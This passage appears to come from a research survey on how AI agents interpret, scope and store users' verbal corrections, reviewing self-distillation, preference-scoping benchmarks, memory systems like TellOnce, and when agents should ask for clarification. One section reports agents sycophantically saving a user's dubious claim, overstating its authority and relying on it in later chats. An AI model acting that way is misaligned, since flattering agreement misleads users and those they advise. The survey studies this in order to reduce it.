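It may seem odd that self-distillation lowered the average score, since the self-teacher had the rubric and the model did not. Zhu and colleagues prove that a small step towards a better teacher can make a model worse. When the model takes a small step of size η towards the self-teacher's predictions, its expected reward changes by approximately

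η × Cov(R, log(q/p)).

Here R is the reward for each option, p is the model's probability of choosing it and q is the self-teacher's. The covariance, weighted by p, is positive if the options the self-teacher favours more than the model does also tend to earn higher rewards. This may not hold even if the self-teacher earns a higher reward on average.

Their proof includes an example with three options, which could be three sizes of discount.

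| Discount | Reward | Model | Self-teacher | Model after a step of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 1 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.064 |
| 20 per cent | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.387 |
| 30 per cent | 0 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.549 |
| **Expected reward** | | **0.275** | **0.325** | **0.257** |

The self-teacher does better because it chooses the best discount six times as often, though it also chooses the worst one more often and almost never chooses the middle one. The model rarely offers the best discount, 10 per cent, so a small step adds little probability to it. Most of the probability that leaves the middle option goes to the worst one, and the expected reward falls.

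In this example the drop in expected reward would be temporary. If the self-teacher stayed the same and the model went on to match it completely, the expected reward would rise to 0.325. The proof therefore shows that matching can lower the reward before the match is complete, but it doesn't by itself explain why performance was still lower after 400 steps of training. Zhu and colleagues present it only as a plausible explanation.

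CoCA avoids the problem because the self-teacher's preferences never determine whether the credit is positive or negative. This appears to matter, since CoCA's average fell from 64.5 to 54.2 when the divergence was replaced with the log ratio that SDPO uses. A likely reason is that the log ratio gives the most weight to words that the criterion makes more probable. When an answer fails the criterion, the budget is negative, so the heaviest penalty falls on the words that came closest to meeting it.

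### Why self-distillation helped with code

Self-distillation scored 7.6 points higher than GRPO in Hübotter and colleagues' coding experiment, but almost 5 points lower than the untrained model in Zhu and colleagues' experiment. Model size can't explain the difference, since both experiments used Qwen3-8B.

The most likely explanation is the feedback. In the coding experiment, it included the errors from a particular attempt or a program that had passed the tests. A rubric is the same for every attempt, so it doesn't show which criteria an answer has failed. If the self-teacher's prompt includes a rubric requiring an email to explain the delay and limit the discount, its predictions may change in both parts of the email, even if the explanation was fine. Zhu and colleagues found that self-distillation and the observed results pushed in opposite directions for up to 49 per cent of the criterion-token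 pairs they compared, which is close to chance.

HINT's results partly support this explanation, since its self-teacher helped when given a diagnosis of the particular run but not when given a successful run. But a correct solution did help in SDPO, so feedback about the specific attempt can't be the only thing that matters.

The tasks also differ. A program either passes its tests or fails them, and a self-teacher that has seen a working program has a clear standard to apply. A medical answer may have to satisfy a dozen criteria at once, and a change that helps with one can harm another. Hübotter and colleagues left open the question of whether SDPO would work for open-ended writing. Even so, in Zhu and colleagues' experiment, the damage extended beyond answers that a judge marked against a rubric to two multiple-choice tests, MedQA and GPQA, where scores fell by about 3 points.

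Technical details may also account for some of the difference. Because the self-teacher shares the model's weights, it changes as the model learns, and the two can drift together. In the coding experiment, accuracy peaked at 36.1 per cent when nothing restrained this drift, and training eventually became unstable. Accuracy reached 48.8 per cent with a self-teacher frozen at its starting point, and about 50 per cent with one that could change only slowly. A less careful set-up could therefore have made SDPO perform worse than GRPO instead of better.

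Researchers could separate these explanations by repeating Zhu and colleagues' experiment with a self-teacher that sees only the criteria each answer failed. If the average still fell, the problem would lie in the task or the training method rather than in feedback that doesn't mention the answer's faults.

### Credit that depends on the request

Even when feedback concerns a particular attempt, a self-teacher may change its predictions for words that have little to do with the problem. *From Generic Correlation to Input-Specific Credit in On-Policy Self Distillation* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines a model's answer to a programming problem about strings of zeros and ones. The self-teacher's signal rewarded the word "import" and the phrase "To solve this problem efficiently" about as strongly as the words describing the algorithm.

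They explain this by adding up SDPO's log ratios over a whole answer y. The sum is

log [P(f | x, y) ÷ P(f | x)],

which measures how much more predictable the feedback f becomes once the answer is known. This holds only if the model's predictions with and without feedback are consistent with a single set of underlying probabilities, which training does not guarantee. An answer can raise the sum by dealing with the particular problem, or by using phrases that tend to go with that kind of feedback whatever the problem is.

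Their method, CREDIT, separates these by changing the request. It keeps the answer and the feedback, replaces the problem with another one from the same training batch, and recalculates each token's probability. If a token is still probable, it probably has little to do with the original problem. The input-specific part of the signal is

log π(v | x, f, y₁…yₜ₋₁) − average of log π(v | x′, f, y₁…yₜ₋₁),

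where x′ stands for the substituted problems. The following probabilities are again invented.

| | "import" | "swap" |
|---|---|---|
| Right problem, no feedback | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Right problem, with feedback | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Different problem, same feedback | 0.85 | 0.02 |
| SDPO's advantage | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Input-specific part | 0.06 | 3.40 |

The feedback makes each of the two words one and a half times as probable, so SDPO treats them alike, even though only "swap" depends on the problem. In Shen and colleagues' real example, the input-specific part favoured "swap" and "contiguous", which were relevant to the problem, and counted against "median", which belonged to the wrong algorithm.

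CREDIT takes SDPO's advantage and subtracts only a tenth of the log probability under the different problem, which would give 0.42 for "import" and 0.80 for "swap". It uses one substituted problem for each answer, so it needs little extra computation. Shen and colleagues found that CREDIT had better overall results than SDPO and GRPO on coding, science and tool-use tasks. It helped most with the weaker of their two models and in subjects where SDPO had been less reliable, and roughly matched SDPO where SDPO was already strong.

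CREDIT doesn't remove the risk that Zhu and colleagues identified, because the self-teacher still determines which words to encourage and which to discourage. CREDIT also assumes that generic words are unlikely to be the target of the feedback. That assumption suits programming, where "import" is rarely the mistake. But a manager who writes "Stop grovelling" is objecting to phrases such as "we are so deeply sorry", which could appear in almost any apology. A self-teacher given that feedback would make the phrase less probable whichever client the email was for, so CREDIT would treat much of the change as generic and weaken the penalty. Subtracting only a tenth keeps this loss small, but subtracting more could remove much of the correction the manager asked for.

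## Deciding how widely a correction applies

Even if the assistant works out that "That's too much" was about the 30 per cent discount, it can still misjudge how widely the correction applies. Suppose the manager only had two-day delays in mind. The assistant would apply the correction too widely if it also cut the discount for a client whose chairs never arrived, and too narrowly if it offered 30 per cent again the next morning to another client with a two-day delay.

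### Training on cases where nothing should change

*RLVF* (Stephan, Khazatsky et al., 2024) appears to be the first paper to study overgeneralisation from verbal feedback directly. One of its examples is "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss." A model that learns this too broadly might also stop using emojis in messages to the user's friends. The paper's method, C3PO, therefore trains a model both on requests where the feedback applies and on requests where the model's behaviour should stay the same.

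GPT-4 first lists categories of request in which the feedback might matter. For each category, it writes some requests the feedback applies to and others that only look related. Completely unrelated requests come from an existing collection. In one example, the feedback was that the model should answer specific Python coding questions with code alone.

| Type of request | Example | Desired answer |
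|---|---|---|
| In scope | Write a basic Queue class in Python. | Code alone |
| Near scope | Is Python or Julia more popular for NLP? | Same as before |
| Out of scope | When did the Haitian revolution begin? | Same as before |

Without the near-scope requests, a model could learn to drop its explanations whenever somebody mentions Python.

The original model then answers every request. For the in-scope ones, it also revises its answer to follow the feedback. Training minimises a combined loss,

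L = L_DPO(in scope) + λ₁ L_SFT(out of scope) + λ₂ L_SFT(near scope).

The DPO term, short for direct preference optimisation, teaches the model to prefer the revised answer y⁺ to the original answer y⁻. For a request x it is

−log σ(log [π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)] − log [π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)]),

where π is the model in training, π₀ is the original model and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Before training the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the revised answer and halves that of the original, the loss falls to 0.22.

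The two SFT terms apply the ordinary fine-tuning loss to the original model's own answers. They pull the model towards its old behaviour on requests that the feedback doesn't cover, and λ₁ and λ₂ set how strongly.

Stephan and colleagues show that, at one setting, the DPO term would in the ideal case make the model answer in-scope requests the way the original model does when it revises an answer given the feedback. Like other training on revisions, it would therefore also teach the model any unrequested changes the revisions contain.

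The researchers tested C3PO on 100 pieces of feedback, writing half and using GPT-4 to write the rest. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on each piece separately. GPT-4 or a simple rule then compared the new answers with the original model's. The score for requests the feedback applies to runs from −1 to 1, and higher is better. The score for other requests runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the model's behaviour shifted, so lower is better.

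| Method | Follows feedback in scope | Changes behaviour elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback in the prompt | 0.677 | 0.503 |
| Feedback in the prompt, with reasoning about relevance | 0.402 | 0.246 |
| Fine-tuning on revisions | 0.470 | 0.269 |
| Fine-tuning on revisions and unchanged answers | 0.367 | 0.133 |
| DPO term alone | 0.326 | 0.517 |
| C3PO | 0.563 | 0.150 |

The prompt told the model to apply the feedback only where it was relevant, but the model's behaviour still changed a great deal elsewhere. Stephan and colleagues summarise the result as a 30 per cent reduction in overgeneralisation, with adherence comparable to prompting. The averages in the table show a larger reduction, from 0.503 to 0.150, and a noticeable loss of adherence. The SFT terms were essential, since the DPO term alone did worse on both overgeneralisation and adherence.

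GPT-4 determined which requests were in scope, and the test requests came from the same categories as the training requests, so the scores measure how well the model learned the scope GPT-4 set, which may differ from the one the user intended. The emoji and Python examples also state their scope. "That's too much" doesn't, so GPT-4 would have to guess which requests it covers before C3PO could begin.

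An agent will also receive more than one correction. When the researchers trained separate weight changes for two pieces of feedback and added them together, the combined model followed both about as well as before. They tried this on only ten pairs, so it is unclear whether it would work with dozens of corrections, some of which conflict.

### Preferences applied in the wrong situation

Later work on training with critiques has mostly had other aims. *More Than a Score* (2026) contrasts offline methods that limit changes in unrelated contexts with recent studies that combine critiques with numerical rewards during reinforcement learning. Much of the newer research on scope is about assistants that store what they know about a user as text. A stored preference may not have started as a correction, but the assistant must still work out where a note such as "prefers no emojis" applies.

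*CUPID* (2025) comes closest to inferring scope from corrections. Its simulated users reveal their preferences gradually through feedback in earlier sessions, and a model has to work out which preference applies in the current context. All ten models included many irrelevant preferences (precision was below 50 per cent) and missed many relevant ones (recall was below 65 per cent).

Models also overapply preferences that somebody has stated plainly. In *BenchPreS*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) gave ten models the profiles of users who liked things like jokes, emojis or bold text, then asked for formal messages to people such as tax officials and loan officers. Gemini 3 Pro applied 88.7 per cent of the preferences that suited the message and 86.5 per cent of those that didn't. GPT-5.2 was the most selective but still applied 41.0 per cent of the unsuitable ones. Step-by-step reasoning made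 models more likely to apply both kinds.

A prompt telling the model to leave out unsuitable preferences sharply reduced Gemini's rate of wrong applications, to 12.8 per cent, while its rate of right ones fell by only about four points. This weakens the case for training over prompting. C3PO's results had seemed to support that case, because the small Mistral model lost much of its adherence when it had to reason about relevance first.

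However, jokes obviously don't belong in a letter about unpaid tax. In *PairPref*, Lu, Wu and Zhang (2026) tested less obvious cases with newer models. They wrote 1,227 pairs of situations in which the preference and the request stay the same but the preference should affect only one answer. In one pair, a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee asks what to order at a market. The user can afford it in the first situation, but in the second has only enough credit for coffee from a self-serve urn. Claude Opus 5 picked the right reply to each situation from a list of four, but when it wrote its own answer to the second, it told the user to skip the urn and visit another shop later.

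| Model | Picked the right reply in both situations | Wrote a suitable answer in both | Applied the preference in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.4% | 9.3% | 88.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.9% | 17.9% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.9% | 18.3% | 75.1% |
| Grok 4.6 | 23.6% | 3.6% | 92.0% |

Two people who checked 200 of the pairs agreed almost perfectly about where each preference applied, so the situations were not especially ambiguous. But the researchers scored written answers strictly. They counted even implicit reliance on the preference as applying it, and they excluded answers that offered one option for each possibility, which some users might have welcomed. With a stricter prompt, GPT-6 Astra's rate of applying the preference in both situations fell only to 54.0 per cent.

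The difference between picking and writing suggests that these models can often recognise the limits of a preference when shown an alternative, but don't set it aside unprompted. Lu and colleagues suggest that a model may treat a stored preference as a requirement and look for ways to satisfy it before checking whether it applies. An assistant with the note "discounts were too big" might likewise look for ways to limit the discount for the client whose chairs never arrived, before checking whether the note applies to that case.

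In *PersistBench* (2026), Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues tested whether models let stored preferences and facts leak into unrelated subjects, and found a median failure rate of 53 per cent across 18 models. They searched for combinations of notes and questions that made models fail, so the figure is a poor guide to how often this happens in ordinary use. A possible remedy is a reward model trained on people's judgements of whether and how a stored memory should shape a reply, which *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes.

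### What a robot keeps from a correction

An agent can avoid some of these mistakes by deciding how widely a lesson applies when it stores it. *Distilling and Retrieving Generalizable Knowledge for Robot Manipulation via Language Corrections* (Zha, Cui and colleagues, 2023) describes DROC, an early system of this kind for a robot arm. DROC uses GPT-4 to decide how to respond to a correction, what to remember from it and when to use that knowledge again.

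In one example, a person asks a robot to put scissors in a closed drawer, and it reaches for the scissors first. The person says, "You should open the drawer first." DROC treats this as a fault in the plan and stores the general constraint that the robot can hold only one thing at a time. The robot then misses the drawer handle, and the person says, "Move a little bit to the right." DROC treats this as a fault in the movement and stores the corrected grip for that task. The constraint can apply to almost any later task, but the grip is useful only for similar drawers.

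DROC finds relevant knowledge for a new task by first picking earlier tasks with a similar meaning. It then compares images of the objects, because two drawers may have the same description but different handles. When hanging cups on a rack, for example, the robot has to turn an upright cup over but can hang an upside-down one directly. It therefore needs to retrieve the lesson from a cup with the same orientation, even if another cup is closer in colour.

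Zha and colleagues compared DROC with a version that retrieved whole saved plans without extracting lessons from them. The table shows the average number of corrections the robot needed on a new, related task.

| What the robot had to carry over | DROC | Saved plans only |
|---|---|---|
| A user's preference | 0.5 | 1 |
| What the robot or task allows | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| Common sense | 0 | 1.5 |
| Facts about the scene | 0.5 | 1.5 |

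These averages come from seven tasks with three trials each, and the researchers chose new tasks to which the lesson applied. The averages show that DROC applied lessons widely enough, but only the cup test gave it much chance to apply one too widely. The scope of a correction also includes how long it applies. One stored fact was that a white shelf was full, which stops being true once somebody clears it.

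### Turning corrections into rules

Coding agents now routinely store corrections. According to Anthropic's documentation, its agent Claude Code writes "feedback" notes that record users' corrections and the approaches they have approved. Each project has its own folder of notes, so a correction applies by default only to the project in which the user gave it. This default suits "use the test database" better than "stop writing such long explanations", which a user might have to repeat in every project. Users can also write rules that cover all their projects or only certain files. If two of these rules conflict, Claude Code may follow either.

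Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *TellOnce*, try to infer the scope from the correction itself. Their system works alongside a coding agent and leaves the agent's weights unchanged. When the user sends a message, it goes through these steps:

1. **Detection:** A model reads the message alone and decides whether it might contain a lasting correction. If in doubt, it assumes that it does.
2. **Interpretation:** The model reads the recent conversation to work out what the user rejected and what is still acceptable, and quotes the user's exact words as evidence.
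3. **Extraction:** It records the behaviour the user wants, the scope, any conditions and any exceptions.
4. **Reconciliation:** It compares the result with the existing rules, then reuses, revises or replaces one of them or adds a new one. It removes an old requirement only if the user has explicitly withdrawn it.
5. **Preparing a check:** Where possible, it writes a test of whether the agent has followed the rule, and tries the test on made-up examples before using it.

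The user's wording often indicates how long a correction should last. "For this refactor only, add no dependencies" applies only to the current task, while "in this project, do not add new dependencies" sets a rule for the whole project. Similarly, a user who normally wants short answers can say "be detailed this time" without changing the stored preference, or change it by saying "from now on, be more detailed".

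If TellOnce's model can't tell what a correction refers to, it looks up to five earlier passages from the same session and tries once more. If the behaviour or scope is still unclear, TellOnce creates no lasting rule. If a rule is found to be ambiguous at the last step, it stays inactive, so the agent neither sees it nor has to pass a check on it. This prevents overgeneralisation but loses the correction, which might have been saved by asking the user.

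Zhou and colleagues tested these decisions separately, on 192 instructions that expressed 24 behaviours in eight ways each. The model correctly rejected all 48 instructions that applied only to the current task and deferred all 24 that left the triggering condition unclear. It accepted 113 of the 120 that should have lasted. Its decision, scope and triggering condition were all correct for 175 of the 192. Claude Haiku 4.5 got all three right for 160 and deferred 18 of the 24 unclear instructions, so the method's accuracy depends on the model. The researchers wrote the right answer into the wording of each instruction, so the results show that models can recognise a stated scope but leave open how well they would infer an unstated one.

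The system can fail to apply a correctly written rule to the right tasks, because it has to select the relevant rules for each task and this becomes harder as rules accumulate. With 47 rules, it found 93.3 per cent of the relevant ones, and 84.8 per cent of those it selected were relevant. With 497 rules, these figures fell to 80.0 and 70.2 per cent. A correction applies too narrowly when the system misses a relevant rule, and may apply too broadly when it selects an irrelevant one.

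### Knowing a rule and following it

To see how far stored corrections change behaviour, Zhou and colleagues collected 142 cases in which a real user had corrected a coding agent. They turned 19 of these cases into new tasks with 29 checks, such as whether the agent removed its temporary files, and derived rules from the rest. Six models then attempted the tasks.

| What the agent received | Checks passed |
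|---|---|
| No rules | 31.6% |
| Memories retrieved by Mem0 | 42.5% |
| Only the relevant rules | 54.0% |
| All the rules | 55.0% |
| Relevant rules with explicit scope and checks | 70.1% |

Zhou and colleagues call the difference between having a correction available and following it the access–compliance gap. In practice, this gap includes both misjudging how widely a correction applies and failing to act on a known rule. Suppose a user has complained about leftover debug files, and the agent leaves some behind again. The test counts a failure whether the agent thought the complaint concerned only the earlier task or knew the rule applied and forgot to clean up.

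Forgetting or ignoring rules probably explains much of the gap. Agents given only the relevant rules didn't have to work out which ones applied, yet they still failed 46 per cent of the checks. Some repeated the rule in their plans and then didn't follow it. The improvement to 70.1 per cent is harder to interpret because the researchers added explicit scope and checks at the same time. All the corrections came from one user, so the percentages may not hold for other users.

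In the main experiments, simulated users corrected the agents during a set of learning tasks. The researchers then froze the stored rules and gave the agents new tasks without further corrections. The table shows the percentage of questions on which an agent violated at least one applicable preference. PGMem is a rival memory system that stores preferences in a graph.

| Tasks and model | No memory | PGMem | TellOnce's rules as text | Full TellOnce |
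|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Luna | 99.8% | 73.6% | 54.6% | 34.7% |
| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0% | 81.5% | 58.7% | 39.2% |
| ClawArena, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.8% | 88.1% | 86.3% | 68.8% |
| Travel planning, GPT-5.6 Luna | 56.5% | 36.5% | 16.8% | 13.6% |
| Travel planning, GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.2% | 15.6% | 16.9% | 12.6% |
| Travel planning, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.8% | 32.7% | 18.2% | 14.5% |

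For GPT-5.6 Luna on ClawArena, a set of long tasks in which new information keeps arriving, about half of the improvement over PGMem came from the rules alone. Most of the rest came from checking the agent's work and making it revise. Selecting only the relevant rules, without checks, reduced violations by 1.0 to 4.8 points across the six settings, while task scores stayed about the same.

Both experiments count the times an agent fails to follow a preference that applies. An agent that followed every rule everywhere would score well unless the irrelevant rules also damaged its work. TellOnce's results are strong evidence that it makes corrections last, but much weaker evidence that it keeps them within their scope. PairPref measures both, and could help show whether explicit conditions stop an agent from applying a rule in the wrong situation.

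### When the user takes something back

A saved correction can also stay in effect after the user stops wanting it. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies a related problem, in which an agent saves a user's questionable claim and relies on it in later chats. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users when it shouldn't, then persists from one chat to the next. In one example, a user insists that throwing things away is never right and recommends "Sentimental Archiving", and the agent saves this as a preference. When the user asks in a new chat for a decluttering guide for a client, the agent advises the client to catalogue every item.

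The researchers ran 1,600 tasks with sixteen models and two agent systems, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw. Later answers relied on the claim in 68.1 per cent of runs where the agent had saved it and 35.6 per cent of runs where it hadn't. This may be partly because agents are more likely to save claims they already find convincing, but the difference was still 28.4 percentage points when comparing runs of the same task.

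Agents often broadened a claim when they saved it. In 38.8 per cent of runs, the agent recorded the claim with more authority than the user had given it, for instance by turning an opinion into a settled fact. Saved claims also affected answers on other subjects, where the failure rate was 43.4 per cent, compared with 17.8 per cent when the claim was not saved. Newer models do much better. GPT-5.5 stretched the claim beyond its original scope in 39.8 per cent of runs with Hermes-Agent, and GPT-6 Sol did so in 7.9 per cent. Even among the newest models, though, failures were 2.4 times as common when the agent had saved the claim.

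Mao and colleagues then tried to undo the damage, using the model MiniMax-M3. The table shows how often later answers on the same subject still relied on the claim.

| Correction before the later chat | Hermes-Agent | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 37.9% |
| User takes the claim back in conversation | 33.6% | 35.1% |
| User asks the agent to correct or delete the note | 30.3% | 31.6% |
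| Instruction to treat every note as unverified | 27.8% | 29.4% |

Taking the claim back in conversation helped less than asking the agent to change the note. The differences look small partly because MiniMax-M3 had saved the claim in under a quarter of runs, so most runs had no note to correct. Even after two direct requests, about three quarters of the saved claims were still there, although the agent relied on them less.

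Distrusting every note worked best, but it could also make an agent ignore corrections that the user still wants it to follow. Mao and colleagues measured only the harm from bad claims, so how serious this problem is remains unknown.

TellOnce revises the rule that the user has changed their mind about. On 16 real corrections, it made the right kind of update in 15, but also identified the right existing rule in only 13. Most of the errors occurred when several stored rules were closely related. For example, if the firm's assistant has separate rules about discounts for late deliveries, damaged goods and regular clients, and a manager says "You can be more generous now", the assistant has to work out which rule to change.

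## When the agent should ask, or doubt the correction

The assistant could ask the manager which discounts can be more generous, instead of leaving an unclear rule inactive as TellOnce does. But questions take up the manager's time, so an assistant that asked about every remark would be little help.

### When a question is worth its cost

An agent should ask if the loss it expects from acting on its best reading is greater than the cost of asking plus the loss it still expects after the answer:

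(1 − p) × L > c + r.

Here p is the probability that the best reading is right, L is the loss from acting on a wrong reading, c is the loss from asking the question, and r is the expected loss after the answer.

Suppose misreading "That's too much" would waste 10 minutes and asking a question takes 2. If the manager's answer will certainly settle the matter, r is zero.

| Probabilities of the two readings | Expected loss from acting | Expected loss from asking | Better choice |
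|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 4.5 minutes | 2 minutes | Ask |
| 0.95 and 0.05 | 0.5 minutes | 2 minutes | Act |

The assistant may also misunderstand the answer. If it would do so three times in ten, r would be 3 minutes and asking would lose 5 minutes on average, so even at 0.55 guessing would be better. Higher stakes favour asking. If the assistant is about to save the correction as a rule for every future apology, a misreading might waste 100 minutes. The expected loss from acting at 0.95 is then 5 minutes, so the question is worth asking. The tower-building agent used a simpler rule, asking about a colour whenever no explanation was probable enough.

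*When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (Pathak and Krishna, 2026) applies this comparison to a simulated robot that has failed at a task and may not know why. The right repair carries a penalty of 1 unit, or 11 in total if the robot tries a wrong repair first, and asking a question adds 3. The person's answer is right 80 per cent of the time, unhelpful 15 per cent and wrong 5 per cent. With these numbers, the robot should ask if its own diagnosis has less than a 59 per cent chance of being right. That threshold would rise to 82 per cent if a question added only 1 unit, and the robot should never ask if a question added 10.

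None of the six open models that Pathak and Krishna tested, with 7 to 16 billion parameters, followed this pattern. Qwen2.5-VL asked every time, however large the penalty for asking, while Llama asked in only 19 to 29 per cent of cases, even when the penalty was small. Asking helped the four models with usable data, which chose the right cause 70 to 81 per cent of the time after a question. Without one, they did no better than always guessing the most common cause. The models' stated confidence was no help in deciding when to ask. On one type of failure, Qwen always gave 50 out of 100 and another model always gave 100. Pathak and Krishna therefore recommend basing the decision on a model's measured accuracy.

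A robot may also be able to check its own sensors, which takes less effort than asking a person. When an object slipped from the gripper, a simple program could identify the cause from the robot's force readings 99 per cent of the time, but from camera images only about 55 per cent of the time. An assistant can likewise reread the manager's earlier messages before asking a question.

### Open questions and named candidates

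In *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems*, Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues (2015) collected 2,053 cases from everyday conversation in which someone signalled a problem with what another person had just said. They found the same three main types in all 12 languages they studied.

| Type | Their example | The assistant's version |
|---|---|---|
| Open request | "Huh?" | "What do you mean?" |
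| Restricted request | "Who?" | "Which part is too much?" |
| Restricted offer | "She had a boy?" | "Do you mean the discount?" |

People generally asked the most specific question they could. Open requests were most common when people had trouble hearing or were busy with something else. Noise raised the estimated probability of an open request from 39 to 78 per cent. A specific question takes more effort to ask but is easier to answer, often with just a "yeah". *The multimodal nature of communicative efficiency in social interaction* reports a weak version of the same trade-off for speech and gestures combined.

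In the email example, the probabilities were 0.56 for the discount, 0.37 for length and 0.07 for tone. If the assistant asks "Do you mean the discount?" and the manager says "yes", the assistant has its answer. A "no" raises the probability of length to 0.83, so the question helps even when the guess is wrong.

But a specific question only covers targets the agent has thought of. If the manager meant that this client had already received three emails that week, both options in "Do you mean the length or the discount?" are wrong, and "What do you mean?" would work better. People may struggle to answer open questions, though. A participant in *Feedback by Design* (2026) said it was hard to explain why a response was wrong, and some participants stopped giving feedback once an assistant had got basic things wrong more than twice. In *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions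 Based on Information Gain* (Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh, 2026), a robot chooses questions partly for how easily people can answer them, because a difficult question may produce a wrong or uncertain answer.

The agent also has to understand the reply. Pathak and Krishna first had the simulated person name the cause using the wording in the robot's list of options. When they replaced these answers with more natural remarks, Qwen's accuracy fell from 79 to 54 per cent. When the person said "only half of it is visible", a model concluded that the robot didn't know the object's name.

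### A robot that asks before it acts

Chisari, von Hartz and colleagues (2025), in *Robotic Task Ambiguity Resolution via Natural Language Interaction*, built a system called AmbResVLM that looks for ambiguity in an instruction before the robot moves. It works in these steps:

1. The model reads the instruction, looks at an image of the scene and lists the objects the task needs.
2. It decides whether the instruction is ambiguous, for instance because there are two cups, and explains why.
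3. If so, it asks the user a question.
4. It uses the answer to identify the right object and point to it in the image.

The researchers tested it on a real robot with three tasks, such as putting a cup on a tray. Each task had four versions, with 20 attempts at each. It succeeded in 97.1 per cent of attempts on average, compared with 69.6 per cent for the best comparison system.

Much of this gain came from the versions where the user wanted a different object from the one in the robot's training, such as a yellow cup instead of a blue one. The comparison system gave users no way to say which object they wanted, and it succeeded in 0, 0 and 30 per cent of these attempts. Across the other nine versions, the averages were 89.4 and 97.2 per cent.

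AmbResVLM was much worse at deciding when to ask. In a separate test on real images, only 48 per cent of the instructions it classed as ambiguous really were. The researchers had aimed for equal numbers of clear and ambiguous instructions, so a system that always asked would have scored about 50 per cent. The robot's success therefore shows that answers are useful, but not that the system asked at the right times. Chisari and colleagues point out that asking too often prevents failures but makes extra work for the user.

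### Whether language models ask or guess

The main 2026 tests of language models use unclear requests rather than unclear corrections. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) took 250 real requests to an assistant and hid either the user's goal or both the goal and some of the details. In one of their examples, a request to summarise an article in five bullet points becomes "Help me work on this article." None of the seven models tested asked a question in more than 11 per cent of cases. GPT-5.4 asked in 1.6 per cent of cases when only the goal was hidden and in 10.8 per cent when some details were hidden too.

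They then tried to make one model, Qwen3.5-27B, ask more. The table shows how often it asked.

| Version of the model | Goal unclear | Goal and details unclear | Complete request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.6% | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| With a prompt encouraging questions | 38.4% | 47.2% | 42.8% |
| Trained to ask | 88.4% | 91.2% | 5.2% |

The prompt made the model ask about clear requests almost as often as unclear ones. Training worked much better. It rewarded each question for the missing information it recovered and for the quality of the resulting final answer. The simulated user answered every relevant question, so the benefit of training would probably be smaller with real people. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) also found prompting inadequate, because models either asked about everything or asked questions too vague to help.

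Models may recognise an ambiguity and still not ask about it. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) had ten older models judge whether questions were ambiguous, and most correctly identified more than half of the ambiguous ones. The models also called many clear questions ambiguous, so some of their correct judgements may reflect a bias towards that answer. When they had to answer the same questions, they asked for clarification at most about 5 per cent of the time.

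More recent agents vary widely in how often they ask questions. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) describes a test in which three agents could question the user during office tasks with missing information. GPT-5.2 asked questions in 52 per cent of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 per cent and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, the first question came about halfway through the task, when an answer could mean redoing earlier work.

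Higher stakes don't seem to make agents much more careful. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) reports tests that varied how clearly an instruction identified what to change and how much damage a mistake could do. Unclear targets were the main reason agents changed the wrong thing, and signs of greater potential damage had only a weak effect. These results may not carry over to corrections, since an agent told "That's too much" can at least compare the complaint with the output it refers to.

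### When the correction is wrong

A question can also express doubt. *Clarifying Intentions in Dialogue* (Schlöder and Fernández, 2015) reports that recordings of design meetings contained 53 questions that checked what a speaker intended, such as "Meeting's over?", and 77 that asked for more information before agreeing, such as "Why?" An assistant that asks "Do you mean the discount?" is trying to work out what the correction refers to, while one that asks "Didn't we promise this client 30 per cent?" already knows and suspects that the manager is mistaken.

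Most of the systems in earlier sections assume the speaker is right. The tower-building agent, for example, responds to a surprising correction by revising its beliefs about the colours. But suppose the manager looks up the wrong order and writes, "The chairs were a week late, not two days." If the assistant assumes its email was wrong, it will replace a true statement with a false one.

Cheng and colleagues instead treat a correction as a hypothesis. Their agent accepts a claim that its observations confirm and rejects one that they contradict. If the observations don't settle it, the agent can accept the claim, reject it, inspect the world or ask the speaker. Let π be the probability that the claim is true and C the loss from either believing a false claim or rejecting a true one. If an inspection is certain to settle the question, the agent inspects when

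cost of inspecting < the smallest of (1 − π)C, πC and the expected cost of asking.

In one example, a simulated person tells the agent that a saltshaker is in a certain cabinet. With π at 0.5 and C at 1, accepting and rejecting each have an expected loss of 0.5, compared with 0.25 for asking and 0.10 for inspecting, so the agent goes to the cabinet. It can't see inside with the door closed, so it opens the cabinet, finds only a bottle and a plate, and rejects the correction. The agent may conclude that an object is absent only after seeing everything in that place. Without the ability to draw this conclusion, the agent could still confirm true corrections but never rejected a false one.

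The researchers interrupted 162 household games in ALFWorld and gave the agent either a true claim about an object's location or a matching false one, each in three wordings. Always accepting the claim and always rejecting it were each right half the time. The new method was right every time, as was a simpler agent that inspected whenever it could. These perfect scores are unsurprising, because ALFWorld gives a complete and accurate list of what is in each place.

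The more informative experiments measured how much checking the agent could avoid. Cheng and colleagues used training games to estimate where objects usually are, so that the agent no longer treated every claim as equally likely to be true or false. In two sets of games, this saved the equivalent of roughly half an action per case, counting both actions and questions. The agent made 4 errors in the 340 cases of one set and 4 in the 308 cases of the other, where an agent that used the same estimates but never inspected or asked made 32. The results did not establish whether inspecting was better than asking, since an agent that could only ask did about as well in most games.

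Every agent completed every task, even the one that believed every correction, because a false location only sent it to the wrong place first. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about false corrections that do lasting damage. The agents also received each correction as a ready-made claim about one object, so they never had to work out what it referred to.

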